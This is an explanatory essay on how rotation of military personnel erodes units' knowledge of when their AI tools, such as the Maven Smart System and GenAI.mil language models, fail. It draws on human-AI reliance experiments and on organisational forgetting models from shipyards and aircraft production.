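# Personnel rotation and the loss of military units' knowledge of how their AI tools fail

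## What units learn about their AI tools, and why the people who learn it leave

Military staffs use software built on machine learning to find targets in imagery, search documents and draft orders. People who work with one of these AI tools for months learn where it goes wrong. But armed forces reassign their people every few years, and their replacements get the software without the experience. Researchers have studied this kind of loss for decades, in settings such as factories, hospitals and army units, but seldom where the lost knowledge was about AI.

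The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters whose troops deploy at short notice, is one of the few documented cases of a unit learning how its AI tools fail. The corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, which gathers satellite and drone imagery, uses computer vision to mark possible targets, and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors. Soldiers recounted noticing that one algorithm still worked but performed worse when the weather changed. They went to the developers, who improved it for a wider range of weather. Operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling.

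Shifting weather was a *failure pattern* of that algorithm, meaning a kind of case that a user can describe and that the tool gets wrong unusually often. Image detectors have such patterns because developers train them on a limited stock of pictures. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns commanders that AI decision aids are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. GZERO Media (2026) described the same limit when introducing an interview about Maven with the reporter Katrina Manson. Language models go wrong in other ways, which according to CSET include stating false information confidently and making up justifications. Over a few months, a staff officer might find that a model summarizes long reports well but invents paragraph numbers whenever it is asked which regulation applies.

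Experienced users know how to respond to the pattern of a tool's failures as well as how to recognize it. The Maven operators had to decide whether to keep the algorithm running and look over the images by eye, or to switch it off, and then when to switch it on again. *Reliance knowledge* here means everything users know about when to accept a tool's output, when to check it and when to set it aside. Users who apply it well show *calibrated reliance*, relying on the tool where it is right and checking or overriding it where it is likely to be wrong. Others rely on the tool too much or too little. A unit that leaves a detector on in weather it cannot handle will overlook targets or chase false ones, while a unit that switches it off in the first rain and never switches it back on has sent its analysts back to searching by hand.

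The corps reached this point in stages. Probasco describes an early, general skepticism about AI for artillery, which experience overcame, and a later, better-founded skepticism in which operators distrusted particular algorithms at particular times. Newcomers lack that experience. Some will arrive trusting everything on the screen, including the algorithms' errors, while others will dismiss even correct output.

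An outsider cannot tell whether the operators switched off the right algorithms at the right times, because Maven was in operational use when Probasco wrote and the study contains no accuracy figures. People outside the unit probably also knew some of what the soldiers learned, since a contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the software continuously and vendors placed engineers alongside the soldiers.

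Still, very few people may hold this knowledge. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US campaign in Iraq that began in 2003. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff. If only two of the 20 know how a detector behaves in fog, the cell loses that knowledge once both are reassigned.

### The tools and their users in late 2026

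Maven has spread far beyond one corps. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a conference on 22 September 2026 that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He tied the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every echelon of the commands it covers, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

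The language models are available through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Department of Defense opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian employees and contractors. It offers Google's Gemini and, since 31 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and a government version of Grok. Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, compared that with roughly 80,000 users of generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher official count. The total number of users to date cannot be smaller than the number in a single week, so either one of the figures was out of date or the two officials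 were counting different things. By either count, more than half of the workforce has tried the portal.

Users choose among the models themselves. A defense official advised that Gemini is useful for search and ChatGPT for more text-based work (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). That advice is crude reliance knowledge, and someone who has used both models every day for three months will know more precisely when to rely on each. Personnel have also built about 100,000 agents (assistants set up for particular tasks) on the portal. An agent may have failure patterns that only its maker has noticed, and it can stay in use after the maker leaves.

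Units have little experience with these tools even before anyone leaves. Maven's user base doubled between January and September, so at least half of the September users had worked with it for less than nine months. At the start of December 2026, nobody had used GenAI.mil for a full year.

Better design can shorten the time newcomers need, up to a point. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an account from DVIDS, the US military's news distribution service, describes how the Army's V Corps is adopting AI. In it, a member of the corps named Wilson explains that the aim is to build systems that fit the way the unit fights, not to turn every soldier into an AI expert. A simpler interface lets a replacement operate the system sooner, but it does not help them recognize a wrong answer. A replacement who can produce outputs on the first day but cannot yet judge them may be worse off than one who has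 to ask a colleague how the system works.

### Four ways the knowledge leaves

*Turnover* means people leaving a unit and others replacing them, for any reason. The reason matters for reliance knowledge because it determines how many people leave at once and whether anyone can still reach them afterwards.

The familiar way people leave a unit is the *posting cycle*, the regular reassignment of service members to new posts. When the new post is at another base, the US forces call the move a permanent change of station, or PCS. Between 260,000 and 280,000 service members make one each year, at a total cost of about $5 billion, according to the Department of Defense fact sheet *Permanent Change of Station (PCS) Targeted Reductions Review and Personnel Policy Changes*. Jowers (2026), in *Here's where the services stand in cutting PCS moves*, put the usual interval between moves at two to three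 years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Eyes Fewer PCS Moves for Troops to Cut Costs* gives 18 to 36 months.

These numbers are not quite consistent. The active-duty force has roughly 1.3 million members, so 270,000 moves a year means one move per member about every five years. The shorter intervals probably describe officers and career sergeants, who tend to move more often than soldiers on a first enlistment and who fill many staff positions. Two to three years is therefore likely the better guess for people who use Maven in a headquarters. Individual postings take people one or a few at a time, so the colleagues who remain can make up for part of the lost knowledge if they had learned the same things.

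Deployed units change over all at once. In a *relief in place*, one unit takes over another's mission, and the outgoing unit goes home with its knowledge of the tool. If its members learned how a detector behaves over desert in a dust storm, the new arrivals are the ones who now need that knowledge. They may have used the same software at their home base, but in different conditions, and what they learned there could mislead them. Deployments usually last months, so this turnover also happens more often than turnover from the posting cycle.

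The count of moves leaves out some turnover. A captain who has run a headquarters' Maven workstation for a year may take another job in the same building, which the department does not record as a permanent change of station (PCS). The loss is mild as long as the successor knows whom to ask, but it can happen often. Patriot air-defense missile crews, for instance, have tended to hold their positions only briefly.

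People also leave the service altogether when their enlistment ends or they retire. The whole force then loses their knowledge, unless they return as civilian employees or contractors.

In the other three cases, the knowledge one unit loses can help another. An analyst who moves from the 18th Airborne Corps to a different headquarters will probably find Maven there too, and can warn new colleagues about its failures. How much this helps depends on how local the knowledge is. Language models invent references at every base, so a warning about that is useful anywhere. But if a detector confused the farm machinery in one valley with military trucks, to take an imaginary example, only the people watching that valley would need to know. Rotation spreads general knowledge around the force, but it takes local knowledge away from the only unit that can use it. This suggests that a unit with unusual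 terrain, data or missions has the most to lose when its people leave.

### The plan to cut moves

The Department of Defense concluded in 2025 that its people move too often, for reasons unrelated to software. In a memorandum of 22 May, *Permanent Change of Station Targeted Reductions Review and Personnel Policy Changes* (2025), Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of the under secretary for personnel and readiness, cited the strain on families and the disruption of unit cohesion. Hurst told the services to plan cuts to their budgets for discretionary moves. Measured against the 2026 budget, the cuts were 10 percent in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, then 30 percent in 2028, 40 percent in 2029 and 50 percent in 2030. Discretionary moves include transfers within the continental United States, rotations to and from overseas posts, and moves for training.

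In the memorandum, Hurst also asked for career models that let some officers and sergeants specialize instead of collecting general experience, and for promotion rules that would keep "uniquely skilled individuals" in their positions longer. These requests are more relevant to AI tools than the percentages are. Someone who knows how a detector fails might count as uniquely skilled, although Hurst did not mention AI.

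By July 2026 only the Army had set numbers for cutting moves. Jowers reported that its plan removes just over 12,000 moves in fiscal 2026 and more than 13,600 in fiscal 2027, or 4 to 5 percent of the yearly total for all the services. The Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force were still reviewing their policies. A Marine Corps spokesman told Jowers that every one of its moves meets a validated operational requirement, so the service seems unlikely to halve them soon.

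The plan may also do less for reliance knowledge than the headline figure suggests. It sets a target for spending, and the department has not said how many moves should be cut. More important, a soldier who stays at a base may still change jobs. The Army has offered bonuses to certain tank crewmen who remain at Fort Riley in Kansas or Fort Bliss in Texas. A similar offer to Maven operators would keep them reachable by phone, but their commanders could still give them a new job every year. Hurst's request about keeping skilled people in their positions addresses that problem, but the published reports of progress so far concern relocations.

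### When the tool changes and the people stay

A user's knowledge of when to rely on a tool can go out of date before the user leaves the job. The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release. Once the developers had improved the algorithm that performed poorly when the weather shifted, the soldiers' old warning about it was at least partly wrong. A user who kept switching it off after a successful repair would have misjudged it as badly as one who had trusted it too much before.

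Losing knowledge to a tool update needs a different remedy from losing it to turnover. After an update, the unit has to test the tool again to find out how much of what it knows is still true. When a knowledgeable user leaves, what they knew is still true, and the unit's problem is to pass it on in time. Updates matter here mainly because they limit how much of a departing user's knowledge was worth keeping.

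Updates could sharply limit how long a user's knowledge of a tool stays accurate. Someone who spends two years with a tool on a 90-day cycle will see about eight versions of it, and some of what they learned in the first months will be out of date long before they are reassigned. Their departure still matters, because developers repair particular faults while broader tendencies, such as the trouble detectors have outside their training conditions, carry over from one version to the next. A user who has been through several updates has also learned which cases to try first on a new version. That skill stays useful after any single warning is out of date, but the unit loses it when the person leaves, and they may never have thought to write it down.

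## How far knowledge of an AI tool's errors can be put into words and taught

When someone who knows a tool well is about to leave, the unit can write down only what that person can state. A successor who has never seen the fault can act on a note such as "The detector misses vehicles in fog." Other knowledge is harder to record. A staff officer may correctly sense that a paragraph in a model's summary is wrong but be unable to say what raised the suspicion. Psychologists call knowledge that people can use but cannot fully state *tacit*. Experiments since 2019 show roughly what users can learn about a tool's errors and how much of it they can pass on in words. The participants, mostly students and paid online volunteers, used a tool for a single session on tasks simpler than staff work.

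### What makes errors learnable

A tool's *error boundary* separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied which boundaries people can learn through use. They built a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A player could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The researchers had generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

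In one worker's case, the AI tool, Marvin, failed on small circles. She lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on small red circles. She then wrongly trusted it on small blue circles several times before she learned to override those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, she realized that color made no difference. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45. If she had left early, she would have told a successor to distrust Marvin on small red circles, which is correct but leaves out the blue ones.

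Players did better when the rule for Marvin's failures had few conditions. They scored higher when Marvin failed on, say, red squares than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules.

Consistent failure also helped players learn. In some versions Marvin erred on only 85 or 70 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, and players still improved with practice. In another version it erred on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of the rest, and the share of players choosing the better action stayed close to half. Weak incentives may explain part of that result. With a 15 percent error rate, accepting Marvin's verdict earned an average of only 1 cent, so players lost little by giving up on it. Bansal and colleagues dropped the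 lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who were not trying, so ordinary users may learn less than these results imply.

The Maven algorithm that got worse when the weather changed was probably easy to learn about by these standards, because its failures depended on one condition that soldiers could see. A regular fault can still look random if the tool and its user have different information. If a detector fails whenever the camera angle is too shallow, but the analyst's screen does not show the angle, the analyst will see no pattern in the failures and will have no rule to pass on.

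Marvin's players also found out after every round whether they had decided correctly, which staffs often do not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five difficult questions on science, logic and probability with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the always-right model 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong model 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded participants 48 percent of the time and the always-right model 38 percent.

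Unlike these participants, who could not look anything up, a staff officer can check whether a cited regulation exists. Still, if people fail to notice that a model is always wrong, they are unlikely to notice a pattern in occasional errors. A unit that never learns whether its tool's outputs were correct may have little reliance knowledge to lose.

An experiment with speech translation more closely resembled staff work. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 online participants French recordings with English machine translations. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and a program then used the resulting text to answer a question. They earned more if the answer was right and they had requested few retranslations. Over 16 questions, they became better at picking out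 the sentences that mattered.

Participants learned quickest from faults they could see or hear, such as incomplete or unnatural English and words the system had misheard. They made little use of the fact that the system did worse on sports than on science, although the researchers had told them that every passage would be about one or the other. Even a rule with a single condition is therefore not enough if users do not notice the condition. Participants with only basic French struggled to learn where the system failed and tended to request more retranslations to be safe. A unit that gives a translation tool to people who do not know the language should expect them to learn little about the tool's errors.

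Researchers have seldom compared kinds of error in this way, according to *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

### Which patterns deserve a warning

An experienced user may know more failure patterns than a successor can remember. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures for choosing among them. *Coverage* is the share of all the tool's errors that fall under a pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of correct ones, among the cases that fit the pattern. If W is the set of wrong outputs, C the set of correct ones and G the set of cases that fit, then:

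$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|W|} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{|G \cap W|}{|G \cap C|}$$

A staff might check 400 of a language model's outputs, find 40 wrong, and suspect that the errors follow two patterns, which may overlap.

| Cases | Number | Wrong | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates taken from text | 30 | 12 | 18 | 30% | 0.67 |
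| Long documents | 200 | 28 | 172 | 70% | 0.16 |
| All outputs | 400 | 40 | 360 | 100% | 0.11 |

The warning about coordinates is better, even though it covers fewer than half as many errors as the warning about long documents. A successor who follows it rechecks 30 outputs and finds 12 mistakes, or two in every five. Following the long-document warning means rechecking 200 outputs to find 28 mistakes, or one in seven. That is not much better than the one in ten that random checking would find, so a busy officer would probably soon ignore the warning.

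The error ratio that justifies a warning depends on how much harm an error does. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, which means the tool is wrong in at least one of every three cases. They note that in medical diagnosis a ratio of 0.33, or one error in four cases, might deserve a warning. A wrong grid reference in a fire mission would presumably justify a low cutoff too.

Counts this small also leave the true error rate uncertain. With 12 errors in 30 cases, the rate for coordinates could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 58 percent, though even 25 percent is well above the model's average. With two errors in five cases, the plausible range would be 12 to 77 percent. One person may see only five such cases in a posting, which is a reason to pool reports from many users.

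Stringham and colleagues also checked whether real language models have error patterns that pass the test. They sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, five skills reached the cutoff and together covered 37.6 percent of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it covered 11.2 percent, so a warning about that skill would have left out nearly nine in ten of the model's errors. Sorting the problems another way might have turned up more patterns, but users of a better model may still have fewer patterns to write down.

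Both models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer research also finds recurring patterns. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets and found recurring types, including leaving out required details and misreading the question. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models failed them, and the groups were stable and could be interpreted by a person. The method also predicted failures across models. Given one task that a model failed and one that it passed, it would rate the failed task as riskier about 88 percent of the time. Part of what a user learns about one model on GenAI.mil probably holds for the others too.

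An AI tool's errors may be harder to describe on long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models from 2025 many times on the same questions and coding tasks to separate errors that a model repeated on every attempt from errors that varied between attempts. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that varied. When errors vary, a user cannot write that the model always gets a task wrong, because it may get the same task right on the next try.

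Even when an AI tool's individual errors follow no rule, the user can still learn that it is unreliable on a certain kind of task, and what to do about it. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made the errors less erratic. Anyone can pass on an instruction such as "For long planning tasks, run it three times and compare." Comparing runs will not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

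### Teaching people the patterns

Users who know exactly when a tool fails can do more than switch it off. In a project for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues paired people with deliberately flawed AI helpers in the strategy game StarCraft II (*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, 2021). Under set conditions, a helper stopped attacking the enemy and only moved toward it, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

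Players could choose when to use the helper. Their understanding and scores did not improve significantly without explanations, but both improved when players had a guided tutorial and explanations of the helper's actions. Some players then placed their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, which kept the helper fighting. A staff officer who knows that a model invents paragraph numbers can similarly give it the text of the regulation.

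Druce and colleagues do not state how many people took part. The players also had more practice by the time they saw the explanations, so the explanations may not fully account for the result. The account of what players got wrong is at least as useful to a unit as this result. Some players decided after a few failures that the helper was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. A successor with experience of other software may react to a handover note in the same way.

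People do not always value an AI tool less, however, for failing on simple tasks rather than complicated ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and failed on either the simple ones or the complicated ones. Participants then bid money to use it. Those who had seen five errors in ten tasks bid 21 cents, compared with 27 cents for those who had seen one. But failures on simple diagrams did not lower bids measurably more than failures on complicated ones. Anthis and colleagues think the effect may depend on how clearly users perceive the pattern, though they have not yet tested this.

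Studies that tried teaching people about real models have had mixed results. For *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues wrote a program that looked for groups of cases in which people should rely on an AI more or less than they did. A language model described each group in about a sentence. Participants worked through an example from each group, found out whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description.

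In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with the help of an image detector. Those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6 percent of the time, and those who had not were right 77.2 percent of the time. In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects, with advice from GPT-3.5-turbo. The lessons did not improve accuracy on these questions, which was 74.4 percent with them and 75.0 percent without.

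Mozannar and colleagues suggested two reasons: the model was about 20 points more accurate than the participants, and its explanations often included statements of uncertainty, so people already had a hint of when to doubt it. Stringham and colleagues later tested the program on failure patterns they already knew and found that its descriptions tended to miss important details. They also argued that accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. An officer who knows that a model translates Dari badly but cannot read Dari will not produce a better translation, but the knowledge is still useful because the officer can send for a linguist.

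They therefore repeated the MMLU experiment but asked people to predict failures. Twenty participants looked at 20 questions and said for each whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses generated by Mozannar's program and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points, compared with 11 for people with it.

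The results by subject were much less even. On general facts, correct predictions rose from 13 to 87 percent, and on elementary mathematics from 60 to 92 percent. On moral scenarios they fell from 64 to 12 percent, and on machine learning from 50 to 8 percent. None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios. Participants had learned that the model did well on questions about sociology, and seem to have put moral scenarios in the same category. A description can make people worse at judging cases it doesn't cover. If a unit writes that a model is "reliable on doctrine", its successor may also trust the model on military law.

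Much of the overall gain may have come from participants learning when no warning applied, which is a useful skill but different from recognizing a failure. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognize this. Participants scored zero on these questions before the lesson, when they had not yet seen any descriptions, and 63 percent afterward. If the overall score included these questions, they alone raised it by about 16 points, roughly the size of the whole average gain.

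The experiment had other limits. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited after a pilot in which only two of six online workers seemed to understand the task. The model was already old. The session took no more than 75 minutes, so nobody knows what participants would have remembered a month later. No comparison group answered the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the gain could come from seeing them again. But the descriptions mentioned nearly all the subjects on which participants improved and none of those on which they got worse, which practice alone is unlikely to explain. Written warnings probably do change what people expect of a model, for better or worse depending on how well people match a warning to a case.

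One way to help keep a successor from applying a warning too widely is to include similar cases that the tool handles correctly. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated method that pairs a model's failures with similar cases it got right, then has a language model describe the failure using both. A unit could do this by hand, noting for example that the tool gets coordinates wrong when it takes them from running text but not when it copies them from a table. It is still an open question whether people use such paired warnings more accurately.

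Vague warnings seem to do less good. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, summarizes a randomized trial with 400 participants that tested three measures, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of words where the model's uncertainty was high. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, participants became more confident after making a poor decision. A note telling newcomers to be careful with the model would probably work about as well as the disclaimer.

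### What resists wording

A departing user who cannot explain when an AI tool fails may have tacit knowledge of its failures, or may simply not know. In an earlier experiment that Mozannar and colleagues recall, participants studied cases in which a simulated AI did much better or worse than people, and wrote their own descriptions of those cases. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the participants who wrote accurate ones performed significantly better on the task. If the others had known the patterns but been unable to describe them, they should have done about as well.

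People can also give a confident explanation that is wrong. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records people thinking aloud while they worked out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. One player believed a shape had to enter another before its length could change, and later discovered that clicking on its end was enough. The researchers counted 15 such false conclusions across 144 playthroughs and saw players correct 11 of them. They caution that spoken reports may not express every change in a player's understanding. An exit interview could therefore miss some of what a user knows and record some false beliefs.

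After the translation experiment, Han and colleagues asked participants which signs of a bad translation they had learned to look for. The answers closely matched the researchers' own categories, and participants most often mentioned unnaturally literal phrasing. People could name many of the cues they used, but the description "unnaturally literal" helps only a reader who can recognize such phrasing. A dozen marked examples would probably be more useful to a successor who is worse at recognizing it.

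Examples can also mislead, because people draw conclusions from them that are wrong about the tool. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 judgments about where a model would succeed, made by people who had seen what it got right or wrong elsewhere. People generalized in consistent ways, but language models did not always perform as people expected. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them. A set of examples therefore needs a sentence saying what the errors have in common, and some similar-looking cases that the tool got right.

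A person's sense of which answers are wrong can also mislead them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent wording and citations strongly shape how people judge a model's text, and can hide factual errors. An officer who has learned to distrust clumsy sentences may therefore accept a false statement that reads well.

The unit can test such a feel even if nobody can explain it. For a few weeks, the officer could mark every output that seems off before anyone checks it. The unit could then calculate the coverage and error ratio of the marked outputs, as it would for any other group. If 400 outputs contain 40 errors, and the officer marks 50 outputs of which 20 prove wrong, the hunches have a coverage of 50 percent and an error ratio of 0.67. That would make them more valuable than the warning about coordinates. The unit would then have good reason to have a successor work beside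 the officer before the move, and the two could go through the marked outputs together.

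## How fast departures remove knowledge: the arithmetic and the models

It is less urgent for a successor to work beside a departing officer if four colleagues who can spot the same errors will be in the unit for another year. A unit can estimate how long knowledge from a particular incident will last from the length of its tours and the number of people who saw it. Broader know-how is harder to count, and the best estimates of how fast organizations lose it come from shipyards, an aircraft plant and ambulance companies.

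### How long the witnesses stay

Suppose a detector marks a fuel truck as a missile launcher, and k people in the unit see the mistake. Everyone serves a tour of T months, and people arrive at an even rate, so on the day of the failure a witness is equally likely to be at any point in the tour. After t months, the chance that a particular witness has left is t/T. If the witnesses arrived independently of one another, the chance that all of them have left is t/T raised to the power k. The chance that at least one is still in the unit is therefore, for any t up to T:

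$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k$$

With tours of 24 months, this gives:

| Months since the failure | One witness | Two witnesses | Three witnesses | Five witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 75% | 94% | 98% | over 99% |
| 12 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| 18 | 25% | 44% | 58% | 76% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each extra witness to a failure delays the loss of knowledge by less than the one before. With a tour of T = 24 months, the last of k witnesses leaves after kT/(k + 1) months on average, which is 12 months for one witness, 18 for three and just under 23 for twenty. All of the witnesses will have left after two years, however many there were.

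Real units differ from this model. Two witnesses who arrived together will leave together, so they count as one. That would be common in a unit where most moves fall in the summer, when children are out of school. Tours also vary in length, which raises the chance that a witness is still there, because some stay far longer than average. If people left at random, after 24 months on average, a single witness would have a 47 percent chance of still being there at 18 months, instead of the model's 25 percent.

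The formula also assumes that every witness still in the unit remembers the failure. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), Bailey paid people to learn to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. How much people forget on such tasks depends mainly on how much they learned and how long ago. Remembering an incident is different from remembering a procedure, so the experiment does not give a rate of forgetting for staff officers. But if each witness had only an even chance of remembering the failure after 18 months, the chance that a unit still had at least one of three witnesses who remembered it would drop from 58 to 33 percent.

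However, the formula holds only if the witnesses tell nobody. If one of them tells a colleague who arrived last week, the knowledge could stay in the unit for almost another full tour.

In a relief in place, all the witnesses leave together, so the chance that any of them is still there falls to zero in a day, however many there were. If the failure first appears at a random point in a nine-month deployment, someone there will know about it for four and a half months on average.

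### Seeing the failure again

Once everyone who saw a failure has left, the unit has to encounter it again to learn about it. If a tool makes a certain error once in 200 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 600 uses. For any rare error, the number of uses needed to reach 95 percent is roughly three divided by the error rate. An officer who uses the tool five times every working day would need nearly six months to reach 600 uses, or about a quarter of a two-year tour.

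Seeing an error once is seldom enough to recognize a pattern. The worker who played with Marvin, the simulated inspector, needed several costly mistakes before she understood that it failed on all small circles. The officer would need about 1,260 uses, or a year's worth, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the one-in-200 error three times. If the officer notices only half of the errors, this would take two years, by which time the tour is over.

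An officer who keeps up that pace for 24 months has a 60 percent chance of never seeing a rarer error, one that occurs once in 5,000 uses.

A team uses the tool far more often than one person does. If 20 people each use it five times a day, they have a 95 percent chance of meeting the one-in-200 error at least three times within 13 working days. But if the errors fall on people at random, there is roughly an 85 percent chance that the first three will go to three different people. Each of them will have seen only one odd output, so they are unlikely to notice a pattern unless they tell each other what they saw.

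A busy unit may also see the failure again before its last witness leaves, so that the supply of witnesses renews itself. Suppose the failure turns up r times a month, at random moments, and one person sees it each time. A witness has half a tour left on average, so at any moment the unit will have an average of rT/2 witnesses. The chance that it has at least one is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-rT/2}$$

A unit that uses a tool 1,000 times a month and has 24-month tours will see a one-in-200 error about five times a month, and will practically always have someone who has met it before. If an error occurs once in 12,000 uses, or once a year, the chance that someone in the unit has met it before falls to 63 percent. For an error that occurs once in 50,000 uses, or about every four years, the chance is 21 percent. When that error next appears, probably no one in the unit will have met it, even if it has happened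 there before.

Staggered turnover therefore does little harm to a busy unit's knowledge of common errors. It does the most harm when a failure is rare or the unit seldom uses the tool, and rare failures can still be serious.

### The forgetting model

Much of what experienced users know comes from many small judgments that nobody could trace to one incident. Economists treat knowledge of this kind as a stock that grows with use and shrinks over time:

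$$K(t) = \lambda K(t-1) + q(t)$$

Here K(t) is the organization's stock of knowledge at the end of month t, and K(t−1) is the stock a month earlier. The retention rate, λ (lambda), is the share of the old stock that survives the month, so the rate of *knowledge depreciation* is 1 − λ. The experience the organization gains during the month is q(t). Researchers usually measure it by output, such as the number of ships a yard completes. For an AI tool, a sensible measure might be the number of outputs that someone checked.

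If λ equals 1, the organization loses nothing, and its knowledge is the sum of everything it has ever done, as in the traditional learning curve. If λ is below 1, recent experience counts for more, and anything done a year ago counts for λ¹² of its original value.

Depreciation also limits how much knowledge a unit can build up through steady use. If q is the same every month, the stock levels off at q/(1 − λ). That limit is 25 months' worth of experience when λ is 0.96 and four months' worth when λ is 0.75. At 0.75, a unit that had used a tool for three years would know hardly more than one that had used it for a year.

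Nobody can observe K directly, so researchers record how many hours of labor each ship or plane took, assume that the hours fall as K rises, and find the λ that best fits the record. Anything else that slowed the work can therefore look like forgetting. The model also suits a large collection of small skills better than one rare failure, which a unit either knows about or does not.

### Ships, aircraft and ambulances

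Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced this form of the model in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standardized cargo vessels of the Second World War, and concluded that the yards lost knowledge very quickly. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary in which the researcher César Hidalgo puts the loss at 15 to 25 percent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have kept 3 to 14 percent of its knowledge after a year. Argote and her colleagues also tested whether the yards' rates of hiring and separation explained the loss and found no significant effect.

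Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the high rate using primary records from the National Archives and allowing for changes in what the yards were building. The new estimates of forgetting were much smaller, and the true rate "may well be zero." Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6 percent a month and says that an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6 percent a month, which leaves 48 percent after a year, but 3 percent a month leaves 69 percent.

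An earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), had already shown that estimates from these yards are fragile. The estimated rate of learning changed once the calculation included investment in equipment, and part of the measured gain in productivity had come at the expense of the ships' quality. Similarly, a staff that processes more targets an hour after six months with an AI tool may have learned to use it well, or may just have stopped checking its output.

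The best-documented estimate comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), which uses Lockheed's labor records for one airliner, the L-1011 TriStar, built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the labor needed had fallen to about a sixth of what the first took, but it then rose again, which a model of learning alone cannot explain. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and adding forgetting to the model explained about three quarters of the variation that learning alone did not.

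Benkard's preferred estimate of λ was 0.960 a month, with a standard error of 0.003, so 61 percent of the company's experience would remain after a year. By the same estimates, a year without production would raise the labor needed for the next plane by about 36 percent.

Benkard suspected that turnover caused much of the loss. Lockheed's union contract let senior workers claim better jobs that came open and take over junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs. As many as ten people could change jobs because of one vacancy. Lockheed could therefore lose experience at a workstation without losing the employee, much as a headquarters loses its Maven operator to another desk in the same building. But the records covered planes rather than individual workers, so Benkard could not separate the knowledge that departing workers took with them from what those who stayed forgot.

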